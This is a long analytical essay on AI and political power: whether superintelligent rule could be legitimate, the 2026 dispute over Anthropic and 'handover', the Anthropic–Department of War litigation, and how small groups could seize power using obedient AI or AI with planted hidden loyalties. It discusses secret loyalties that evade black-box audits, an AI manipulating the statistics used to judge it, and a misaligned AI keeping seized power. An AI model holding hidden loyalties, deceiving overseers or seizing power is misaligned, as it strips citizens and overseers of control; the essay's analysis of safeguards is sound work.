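The republican philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. A slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. By this standard, a superintelligent ruler dominates its subjects however well it behaves, and greater ability only makes the domination worse. Even if the machine were so benevolent that it could mistreat people only in the sense that a saint could commit murder, citizens would still depend entirely on its character, over which they had no control, and Pettit objects to that dependence. People who care only about how rulers treat them will not be persuaded, but they would also have to accept slavery under a kindly master.

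### Can people hold to account what they cannot understand?

John Rawls holds that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, which requires justifications that citizens can follow. Jürgen Habermas requires that a law be traceable to discussion among free and equal citizens. Laws that a machine made on its own would fail Habermas's test even if the machine explained every one of them perfectly. They would meet the test only if citizens discussed the machine's proposals and adopted them themselves.

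Whether rule by a wiser machine would fail Rawls's test depends on whether people could understand it. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. Nobody needed to state this assumption, because it was always true. A patient enough citizen could get through even a judge's 200-page opinion.

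Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will reoffend, is opaque because its developer kept the workings secret, a problem that disclosure would solve. A superintelligence's reasoning might be incomprehensible to people even if they could inspect every step. Rost expects this to be normal, since a machine restricted to reasoning that people can follow would lose much of its advantage.

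This affects accountability as well as legitimacy. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but a parliament can still question its governor, check whether inflation is on target and appoint somebody else. These checks can partly make up for one another. Rost's most original claim is that they would fail together under a superintelligence, because each requires overseers who can judge the machine's work independently. Suppose that three checks each miss 20 per cent of serious mistakes. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.8 per cent of mistakes get past all three. If all three miss the same mistakes, because no human can recognise them, 20 per cent get through, as many as with a single check.

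Rost tests an imagined superintelligence with limited powers against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience if it fails. Rost finds that even if the machine is at least minimally aligned, it fails four of them for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by enforcing the limits on its scope and having several AI systems check each other. Rost argues that the other two, legitimacy and freedom from domination, would require new political theory.

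One objection is that Rost took the requirements from democratic theory, so a ruler that people cannot understand was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results on the same requirements. This shows that the requirements can be met, but not that they are neutral between democracy and its alternatives. Rost also calls the gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to stop the usual checks from working, so the checks fail almost by definition. It remains an open question whether a real superintelligence would be that far beyond its overseers.

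Rost may also exaggerate how much people need to understand. Hardly anyone can follow a proof that runs to millions of lines, but mathematicians accept one when a much simpler program has checked every step. A machine might discover a vaccine by reasoning that nobody could follow, but its justification for giving the vaccine to the elderly first could be a sentence that everyone understands. Rawls's test applies only to the justification. The problem is most serious for decisions such as a new constitution or a risky foreign policy, which have no simple check and whose justification may be too complicated to follow.

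People could also judge the machine by its results, as passengers judge airlines by their safety records without understanding jet engines. Rost thinks this would become unreliable, because the machine would affect so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate and influence the statistics people used to judge it. An honest machine would not manipulate those statistics, but people could not independently confirm that it was honest.

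### Adviser, ruler under veto, or ruler for good

How much of this applies depends on the machine's powers. A machine that only advises is compatible with all of these theories, because citizens or their representatives still make the law. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar approach to COMPAS, ruling that judges could use its scores but not let them determine a sentence, and that judges had to be warned about its limitations. Rost thinks this works because judges can still form their own opinion, which would be much harder if the adviser were far wiser than the judges.

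Revel and Pénigaud recommend the same limit for AI systems that summarise what a population thinks, with the summaries treated as guidance rather than as binding decisions. They discuss Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then announces who will run the country. The computer's prediction might be perfect, but the other citizens no longer decide anything. Given the pressures to delegate, an AI adviser can end up in much the same position if officials always follow its advice. This first arrangement is therefore legitimate only while people sometimes refuse the advice and can manage without it.

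The second arrangement lets the machine make law unless citizens veto it. The veto gives citizens real power, but much less than self-government would. Suppose that pensions cost 4 per cent of national income and that the median voter wants 6. If citizens can only accept the machine's proposal or keep the current level, they will accept anything between 4 and 8 per cent, since 8 is no further from 6 than 4 is. The machine chooses the figure within that range. If a veto meant that pensions stopped altogether, citizens would accept anything up to 12. A veto therefore gives citizens more power if they can also propose amendments, and if the policy that follows a veto is tolerable.

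People would also need to use the veto in time. In the European Union, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed law deals with a matter that should be left to individual countries. If a third of their votes support the objection, the European Commission has to review the proposal, though it may keep it. Objections first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve parliaments opposed a proposed law on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments did not support it. A citizens' veto would have to be binding, but a population that could not understand a proposal might still veto it at random or not at all.

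The machine's powers might also grow. Rost describes three ways this could happen: legislatures give it more areas because it did well in the first ones, it acts beyond its mandate in a crisis and everyone is grateful, or problems turn out to cross the boundaries between areas. Regular reauthorisation is the natural safeguard. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. But he lived among people who expected him to resign and could have made his life difficult if he had not.

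Under the third arrangement, a majority votes to let the machine rule for ever. The share of voters who have agreed to this would shrink over time, even though the vote may make it seem the most democratic of the three arrangements. Suppose 60 per cent vote in favour, in a country where people vote from 18 until they die at about 80. After about thirty years, half the electorate will have been too young to vote or not yet born, so only about 30 per cent will ever have agreed to the arrangement. After sixty years, almost nobody will have. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports a similar objection from Teslo, that a permanent transfer could prevent later generations from shaping their own choices.

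Constitutions bind later generations too. Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But that rule protects later voters' ability to govern themselves, while the irrevocable vote takes it away. Satisfied citizens would also keep renewing the mandate of a machine that governed well, so permanence matters only when they want to end it. It would stop them from doing so in a panic or because a demagogue had misled them, but a country could deal with that risk by requiring two votes several years apart. The third arrangement is therefore the hardest to justify, even if the machine is as wise as its supporters say.

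### What defenders can still say

The results of government matter as well as its legitimacy. Bad government kills people, and a parent whose child has died of a preventable disease may not care much how a law that would have saved the child was made. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports the argument that people would be unreasonable, and perhaps even immoral, to keep control once AI had proved better than they are at curing diseases and averting disasters. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the statistics show that the cars are safer.

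This argument is strong when the alternative is disaster. If a superintelligence could prevent a nuclear war only by overruling two governments, most people would probably want it to do so. But in ordinary politics, citizens could have most of the benefits of a superintelligence without being ruled by it. A parliament can adopt a cure that a machine has discovered. If it accepts 95 of every 100 good proposals, citizens lose what the other five would have achieved. That might be a great deal, but it is far less than the whole difference between human and machine government.

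Many people who expect a handover see no alternative to it, but do not think the machine would have a right to rule. An engineer at a large AI company told Teslo that permanent disempowerment was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls the expectation a "silent consensus" in the industry. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. If they are right, legitimacy will make no practical difference. But a prediction cannot give anyone the right to rule, and this one might come true partly because people believe it.

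The philosopher Simon Friederich has proposed a different arrangement, in which AGI exists alongside people without taking orders from them. He argues that AGI which obeys its operators is dangerous because it gives them enormous power. Somebody could misuse an obedient machine for as long as it exists, whereas the danger of building a misaligned one may pass once researchers know how to avoid it. He concludes that liberal democracies, if they allow AGI at all, should develop it as an "intergenerational social project". The AGI would respect human and civil rights, contribute to human welfare and resist any individual who tried to take it over.

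Friederich compares such AGI to a university system, whose norms of academic freedom help it resist politicians, and to a constitutional court. The AGI would probably have some preferences of its own, perhaps about whether people live in large cities or what kind of art they make, and people would freely go along with these in return for its help. Friederich admits that the details are tentative, and later came to think that a good outcome might require slowing AGI down radically.

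The proposal deals well with a would-be dictator, whom an obedient machine would serve. It is less clear what the machine should do when 70 per cent of citizens lawfully vote to change how it works. If it complies, it is taking orders, though from the public rather than an operator. If it refuses, it has become a guardian, and Pettit's objection applies. A constitutional court faces the same conflict, but its judges retire and voters can amend the constitution. Friederich's AGI would probably need similar limits to be legitimate, and each limit would also give somebody a possible way to take it over.

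### The dispute over Anthropic

In November 2026 this question became a public argument between AI companies. On the 25th, Mills reported for the news site Axios that executives at other companies were pushing back against a view they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said some employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

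Amodei responded the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he opposes handing governance over to AI, but said that giving it more independence in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives.

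The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Most of the remarks that Mills collected fit Amodei's distinction. In February he had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which could just mean tasks such as driving, and that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to fit. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though Amodei offered this only as one possibility and added that the system could derive its judgements from human values.

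Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's public statements over the years and considers the original accusation uncharitable. But Mowshowitz also thinks that no AI company has a better plan than a handover, and that the only alternative at least as good is not to build superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The public record fits Amodei's account of his own views better than the claim that he wants people to surrender their free will. It contains little evidence of what his employees believe, and the anonymous reports about them came out during a commercial rivalry.

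Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes a similar complaint about Amodei. Anthropic once helped convene about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for Claude, but the company alone decided what to do with them. In September, Amodei told CBS that he favoured some kind of joint governance by democratically elected governments, and said that this would be "the work of years". He has also written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2027. If he is right about both, such an AI could arrive before any democratic body is able to govern it.

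## How a small group could seize power with AI

If AI becomes as capable as Amodei expects before any democratic body can govern it, the few people who direct it could try to use it to take over a country. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many helpers. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to hand over money, and a general strike shut off the city's water and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days. In 1961 generals seized Algiers, but French conscripts there heard President de Gaulle on their transistor radios telling them to disobey. Many did, and the revolt collapsed within a week.

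In a coup, soldiers decide whether to comply partly by guessing what other soldiers will do. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on threats to civilian control, draws on research showing that units are more likely to comply if the plotters appear to have control and support. Suppose an officer cares only about her own safety and would lose twice as much by joining a coup that fails as by opposing one that succeeds. She will join only if she thinks the coup's chance of success is above two-thirds. Each unit that publicly refuses lowers that chance, which makes it safer for her to refuse too.

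Machines that always obeyed would change this calculation even if they made up only part of an army. If a third of the army were such machines, the plotters could count on that third from the start. Human officers would know this, so more of them would expect the coup to succeed, and more would join.

### How AI could replace accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote the main report on this danger, *AI-enabled coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. They identify three risk factors: AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

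American soldiers swear to support the Constitution, and they have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. A government could instead buy military AI that does whatever the president says. It could do this openly, because officials could defend the AI's obedience as ordinary civilian control of the armed forces, and the two would look much the same until the president gave an unlawful order.

AI with a hidden loyalty works normally for its users but secretly serves somebody else. An insider at the company that trains it, or a foreign government, might give it such a loyalty. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that AI which helps to build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. After a few generations, systems serving one person might be at work throughout the government and the army.

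Exclusive access to the best AI would let a few people carry out projects that used to need a large workforce. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and any of them could have resigned or leaked information. A small group with a large AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone that its plan was acceptable, and outsiders might not even know that the workforce existed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that governments have little oversight of the AI that companies use internally. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because investigators would have to examine the best AI using worse AI.

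Plotters who replace people with AI take on a new risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned AI might then keep the power for itself. This risk could deter a general who doubts that the AI is aligned, but not one who wrongly believes it is.

### A head of government

Presidents and prime ministers start with the biggest advantage because soldiers and officials already follow their orders. But a leader who wants to replace those people with loyal AI needs the legislature to fund it, a company to supply it, and officials to write its instructions, and any of these can object. The leader's best chance is to proceed gradually and present each contract as modernisation, which might be true of most of them.

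The next obstacle is carrying out the first clearly illegal act, such as searching the private messages of opposition politicians. In today's governments, many people would have to know about it, and some would probably refuse or tell a journalist. If AI did the searching, perhaps only a handful of people would know. A court could still rule against the government, but only if somebody found out and brought a case.

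Leaders are less likely to survive an open confrontation with the legislature. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens and parliamentary staff obstructed the troops, and many of the soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly. Within three hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Automated units that obeyed the president might have sealed the building before the members arrived.

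Even then, a leader might not control the whole country. American states and counties run elections, for example, and their officials do not work for the president. AI in federal agencies would give the president little extra control over those officials unless the states used the same systems or the president was willing to use force against them.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats this kind of consolidation by a government already in office as probably more plausible than a coup. Historically, democracies have occasionally slid into dictatorship under leaders they elected, but according to 80,000 Hours, mature democracies almost never suffer coups. But a leader who replaces officials with AI depends on whoever supplies and maintains it, so an uncooperative company could be one of the last obstacles to consolidation.

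### A military command

A general has no legal authority over the country, so to overthrow the government he or she would need either human soldiers willing to rebel or enough automated forces to do without them. Armies still consist mostly of people, so the second option is not yet available. But the automated force might not have to be large. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene.

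The general would also have to overcome the other armed services. Many governments deliberately divide their forces so that no commander can act alone, for instance by keeping a national guard outside the army's chain of command. This obstacle remains even with AI if each force has its own systems. The general might overcome it with a large enough lead in hacking to disable the other forces' machines, or if one supplier had built a hidden loyalty into every force's systems.

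Automated forces also need fuel, ammunition and repairs. As long as people provide these, they can stop a coup by refusing to work, though the plotters may take the capital first.

Finally, the general has to govern, which is where Kapp failed. If the ministries still ran on human labour, officials could defeat the new regime by going on strike. If AI did most of the ministries' work, a strike by the remaining officials would hardly matter, provided the AI obeyed whoever controlled the ministries. A country that automates its civil service for good reasons could therefore make itself easier to seize.

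### An AI company

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that an intelligence explosion could make an AI company more powerful than a state, even though such companies have no army and no authority over anyone but their staff. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other, so their products are fairly interchangeable. If AI greatly accelerates research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger difference in ability.

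If research sped up so much that a month brought as much progress as a year used to, a rival three months behind would be behind by what used to be three years of progress, about half the distance between GPT-3 and GPT-6. At the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated for Anthropic, the same rival would be behind by less than six months of progress at the old pace. The kind of lead Cotra describes would therefore require far more acceleration than anyone has yet measured.

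With such a lead, a company could gain power by selling its AI to the police and the army, which would need it because nothing weaker could protect them from AI of the same kind. Cotra says we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". If the AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

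A company that tried to seize power with weapons it built itself would face many obstacles. Weapons need factories, materials and tests, which are hard to hide. Some leading AI companies also rent much of their computing capacity, and their suppliers could cut them off. Selling AI with a hidden loyalty would avoid both problems, because the state would build the weapons and data centres itself. The main obstacle would then be the company's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next AI system. Other employees could expose the group, but they might not know what to look for, and AI might have replaced many of them.

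The government could also arrest the executives or take over the company. A reader of Cotra's essay replied that full or partial nationalisation was much more likely than rule by a company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) similarly argues that a private company is less likely to dominate the world than a government project, because the company's government starts with far more force and can monitor the company and intervene. This argument is convincing if the government understands what is happening, but it may have only a few months to find out. Nationalisation would also give a head of government control of the company's AI, which they could then misuse with fewer obstacles than before.

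### From one country to the world

A group that seized one government would still not control the world. 80,000 Hours points out that no existing institution makes all the important decisions, no country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1 per cent.

Forethought thinks that the first AGI project could turn into a de facto world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would probably have the final say over what its AI was supposed to do, and over any later changes. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control something far more capable than anything its rivals had. Superintelligence might let the board automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The board alone would decide whether to share this power. Forethought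 describes these abilities as speculative and its note as unfinished.

The argument assumes that the project can align its AI. It also assumes an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts long enough to produce a huge advantage, and happens inside a single project that does not depend on outsiders. If any of these assumptions fails, rivals may catch up or outsiders may be able to stop the project.

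If power depended on factories, other governments would have time to respond to a country or company that used AI to outgrow them. A country with a quarter of world output would have to triple it to match everyone else combined, assuming the others did not grow. Even if its output doubled every year, far faster than any economy has ever grown, this would take about 19 months. A company with 1 per cent of world output would have to grow 99-fold, which would take more than six and a half years at the same rate. But a superintelligence would not need to outproduce the world if it found a decisive weapon that was cheap to make.

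Other countries could threaten war, or withhold components needed to make chips, unless the leading country gave them a copy of the AI. The Dutch firm ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But refusing to sell new machines would not affect chips already in data centres, so this threat would take years to work. A threat of war would work sooner, at least from a nuclear power, but it is dangerous, and it is hard to convince anyone that a country would go to war over a computer program. Forethought warns that frightened governments might also steal the AI, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project.

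Forethought therefore suggests offering countries outside the project major benefits and credible reassurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. But a project that will soon be able to break any promise with impunity will struggle to convince other countries that it will keep this one. The rich face the same problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

Countries might be easier to reassure if some of them helped run the project. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to a single government, because the other members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, with different shares for different countries. If votes depended on population, members could gain influence by creating new citizens, which might be easy if digital minds counted. One vote per country would give each person in about 100 small states at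 least 100 times the influence of an American. The members would agree to renegotiate after some years, as governments did with the satellite organisation Intelsat. Setting a date helps only if no member has gained sole control of the AI by then, because that member would have little reason to negotiate.

### Would superintelligence end democracy by default?

Some people argue that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it were aligned and a democracy built it. Liberal democracy depends on nobody being able to overpower everybody else. Suppose a defence agency builds the first superintelligence and the agency's director refuses to give up control of it. The president sends troops, but the superintelligence defeats them. The legislature passes a law, and the director ignores it. After that, elections take place only if the director permits them.

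The last step of the argument is sound, since by Pettit's standard the director already dominates these citizens. The weak points are the earlier assumptions that one person controls the machine and that nobody can stop that person in time.

A rival with a similar system might stop the director. If rivals are only slightly behind, one group is much less likely to be able to overpower all the others. Close rivals offer less protection to ordinary citizens, since two groups with superintelligence might agree to share control of a country. Cotra also notes that a close race leaves developers less time to make their AI safe, and that it is hard to keep several companies level.

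Physical limits would also slow the director down. A robot army takes time to build, and troops might reach the data centre first. These limits matter less if the machine can win by hacking or persuasion. It might cut off the army's communications or convince military commanders that resistance is hopeless.

The state's control of force is most useful before the AI system becomes too powerful to defeat. Until then, the police can arrest the director, but the government must know how capable the system is to act in time. An agency that reports only to its own director could leave the government unaware of this until force would no longer work.

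The best defence is to make sure that no one person directs the AI. Before a system becomes capable enough to help someone seize power, a country could divide control of it, so that one institution runs the data centre, another approves changes to the AI's instructions and a third can shut it down. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every safeguard. If a general, a parliamentary officer and a judge can each block an unlawful order to the AI, a plotter has to win over people in three institutions. But if one contractor maintains the software that all three rely on, the plotter may need to win over only the contractor.

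"By default" is therefore too strong, because the conclusion follows only if the intelligence explosion is fast, long and confined to one project, and if control within that project is undivided. But the claim that democratic countries are not automatically safe is correct. A democracy that let one official control a superintelligence would depend on that official's character, just as a dictatorship depends on its dictator's.

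### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the U.S. government publicly disputed who decides what military AI may do. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

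On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's representatives that the department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. At 3.47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

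Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it due process, but that the Pentagon was free to choose its own suppliers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also fighting a designation under another law. After the ruling, a senior Pentagon official said the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

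The government did better in the other case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, reluctant to overrule the department during an active military conflict. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court upheld the designation on 25 September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The panel split 2–1, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it. The case was still open in November.

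Nobody in this dispute attempted a coup, and both sides could appeal to democratic principles. The government argued that elected leaders, rather than a company, should decide how the army fights. That is a serious argument for anyone worried about companies overpowering states, and Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the department. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. If Anthropic is right about surveillance, "all lawful uses" could include some that voters would never have approved.

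The dispute also shows that a supplier's refusal can do little by itself. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contracts. The company could not see how the department used Claude and could not enforce its terms technically. The department could also turn to competitors. Competition between AI companies makes it harder for any of them to dominate a government, but it also helps a government find one that will agree to its terms. However, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

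### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Almost everyone has an interest in preventing a seizure of power, including most people who are powerful now, such as generals, legislators and the heads of rival companies. But as 80,000 Hours warns, people in authority may remove a safeguard once it becomes inconvenient, so it matters who could remove each one.

AI that refuses unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide. Cotra proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them to do otherwise. This would work best when an order is obviously unlawful, such as one to arrest the members of a parliament before a vote. In 1958 an Israeli court ruled that soldiers must disobey a plainly illegal order, which it described as having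 a "black flag" flying over it, and a similar rule might suit AI.

An AI trained to refuse illegal orders would often face orders that are not clearly illegal. A president could declare an emergency and produce a legal opinion that the order was valid, and the AI would have to decide whether to believe it. Deferring to the president's lawyers would protect very little, but relying on its own reading of the constitution would give the AI a veto over an elected government. Letting the AI refuse to take part would be safer than letting it actively resist, because a mistaken refusal leaves people free to do the job themselves, at least while they still can. Whoever controls the AI's training can also remove its tendency to refuse, and might do so in every copy at once, which nobody can do to an army of people. Making that tendency permanent would prevent this, but would also preserve any errors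 in how the AI judges orders.

If several parties had to approve certain orders to the AI and any change to its instructions, no one person could make those decisions alone. A country might require a minister, a senior judge and a committee of the legislature to agree before military AI could operate on its own territory. The drawback is that getting approval takes time. The American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent, because governments feared that a second person's approval might come too late. Commanders will make the same argument about AI, with some justification for incoming missiles. It is much weaker for domestic operations, where a few hours' delay is rarely disastrous and an unlawful order would do the most damage to democracy.

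Independent audits could look for hidden loyalties before a government relied on a system, but such loyalties are difficult to find even now. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could test models only from the outside seldom found the loyalties researchers had planted, while checks on the training data did much better. Auditors would therefore need access to the company's data and would have to repeat the work whenever the company updated the model. A clean audit also would not show how the government uses the AI afterwards. Anthropic could not see how the Department of War used Claude, so somebody else, such as an inspector who reports to the legislature, would have to check.

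Giving every branch of government access to advanced AI would prevent one branch from having much better AI than the others. A legislature with its own systems could examine the executive's contracts and question its claims about security, and a court could check evidence too complicated for its staff. Cotra would go further and require companies to sell any model they use internally to any buyer. That would make a secret lead almost impossible, but it would also give criminals the most capable AI as soon as the company had it. Requiring access only for public institutions would avoid most of this danger. But this would not help much if every branch used the same model, because a single hidden loyalty in that model could compromise all of them.

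A legislature that wants AI to help it check the president would be safer with its own contract for access. In August 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of the American government, but the agreement was with the General Services Administration, which is part of the executive branch.

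## Lasting autocracy and failing states

A group that seized a government with the help of AI, or an elected leader who gradually became a dictator, would still have to hold on to power. Autocrats have usually lost power in the end, but AGI might help them keep it. AGI might also weaken some states by making private groups so capable that governments could no longer enforce the law against them.

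Acemoglu and Robinson connected these dangers in a later book, *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). In their account, people are free only if the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. "Society" includes unions, newspapers, parties and anyone else who can organise. They borrow Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, calling a state too weak to govern an "absent Leviathan" and a state nobody can restrain a "despotic Leviathan". Liberty exists in the corridor between them. The corridor is narrow because the state and society both keep trying to gain power, so a country stays inside only if they grow stronger together. For example, industrialisation made it easier for workers to mobilise, and democratic states adapted with social security and formal collective bargaining (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, 2025).

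Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government with AGI could watch and control its citizens far more closely than any can now. If individuals and private groups adopted AGI faster than the state did, they could hide from it, overwhelm it or do without it. Both arguments depend on one side gaining more than the other. If AGI strengthened a government and its critics equally, the country could stay in the corridor. But even a temporary lead might give a government time to outlaw its opponents.

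A country could become more despotic without a dictator. In 2022 Tesla had to recall its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, a habit it had learned from human drivers. The police mostly ignore this when people do it, but software made every instance visible to the regulator. Bullock and colleagues expect cheap monitoring to make enforcement stricter and broader, which would add to the danger of perfect enforcement that Kolt describes. They also worry that a highly automated bureaucracy would leave decisions to very few people unless its designers deliberately spread control.

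A country can have both problems at once. Its police may be able to tap a journalist's phone but unable to stop a gang from extorting shopkeepers.

### What has limited autocracies

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who were forced from office between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth, so dictators have more to fear from their own generals and ministers than from the public.

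A dictator cannot watch a whole country alone, and so needs loyal people to help. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million. If the Stasi had recorded 10,000 words a day from every East German, an AI system that read a million words for ten cents could have read everything for about $6 million a year, or $65 for each Stasi employee. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, though it does not originate authoritarian practices. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, adds that AI helps autocrats with the problem of disloyal agents. A human agent might protect relatives who join a protest, which is not a risk with a program that reads messages. A dictator with such programs needs fewer loyal people, but still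 needs some to make arrests until machines can do that too.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that these states rule by threats, which do not work on an AI agent that breaks the law or spreads sedition, and that AI will leave them with more redundant and discontented citizens. The argument about threats is strong if dictators cannot align their AI, or if opponents can send their own AI agents into the country. But dictators would not need to threaten an aligned system, and it could help them stop discontented citizens from organising.

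Fear also deprives dictators of information, because people tell them what they want to hear. During China's Great Leap Forward (begun in 1958), local officials greatly exaggerated grain harvests. The state took its share based on the reported figures, and tens of millions of people starved. Von Knebel considers poor information a key weakness of autocracies and expects AI to reduce it. AGI could estimate a harvest from satellite images without asking any official. Using it to learn what people think would be harder, since people who know that a machine reads their messages will be careful what they write. The engineers who run the system might also hesitate to let it report bad news.

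Autocracies may have an economic weakness too. Von Knebel cites research finding that income per person rises by about 20 per cent after a country becomes democratic, though studies disagree about whether autocracies are worse at innovation. If AGI did most of the scientific research, a country would lose less by intimidating its scientists.

Even a well-informed dictator with loyal agents eventually dies. In extracts from a chapter on totalitarianism (Econlib, 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's. Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime can last only if it solves the problem of succession. To keep up with freer countries, it has to expose future leaders to them, and those leaders may then lose faith in the regime. North Korea has passed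 power from father to son twice, so the problem can be solved. AGI could make it easier to solve, because a dictator could leave behind a system trained to continue his policies and watch for heirs who departed from them.

AGI would therefore weaken all of these limits, especially rulers' need for loyal people, whose defection has ended most dictatorships. It would also make revolt less effective, because citizens would have lost leverage as workers and the police could find the organisers sooner.

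### Evidence from facial recognition and digital repression

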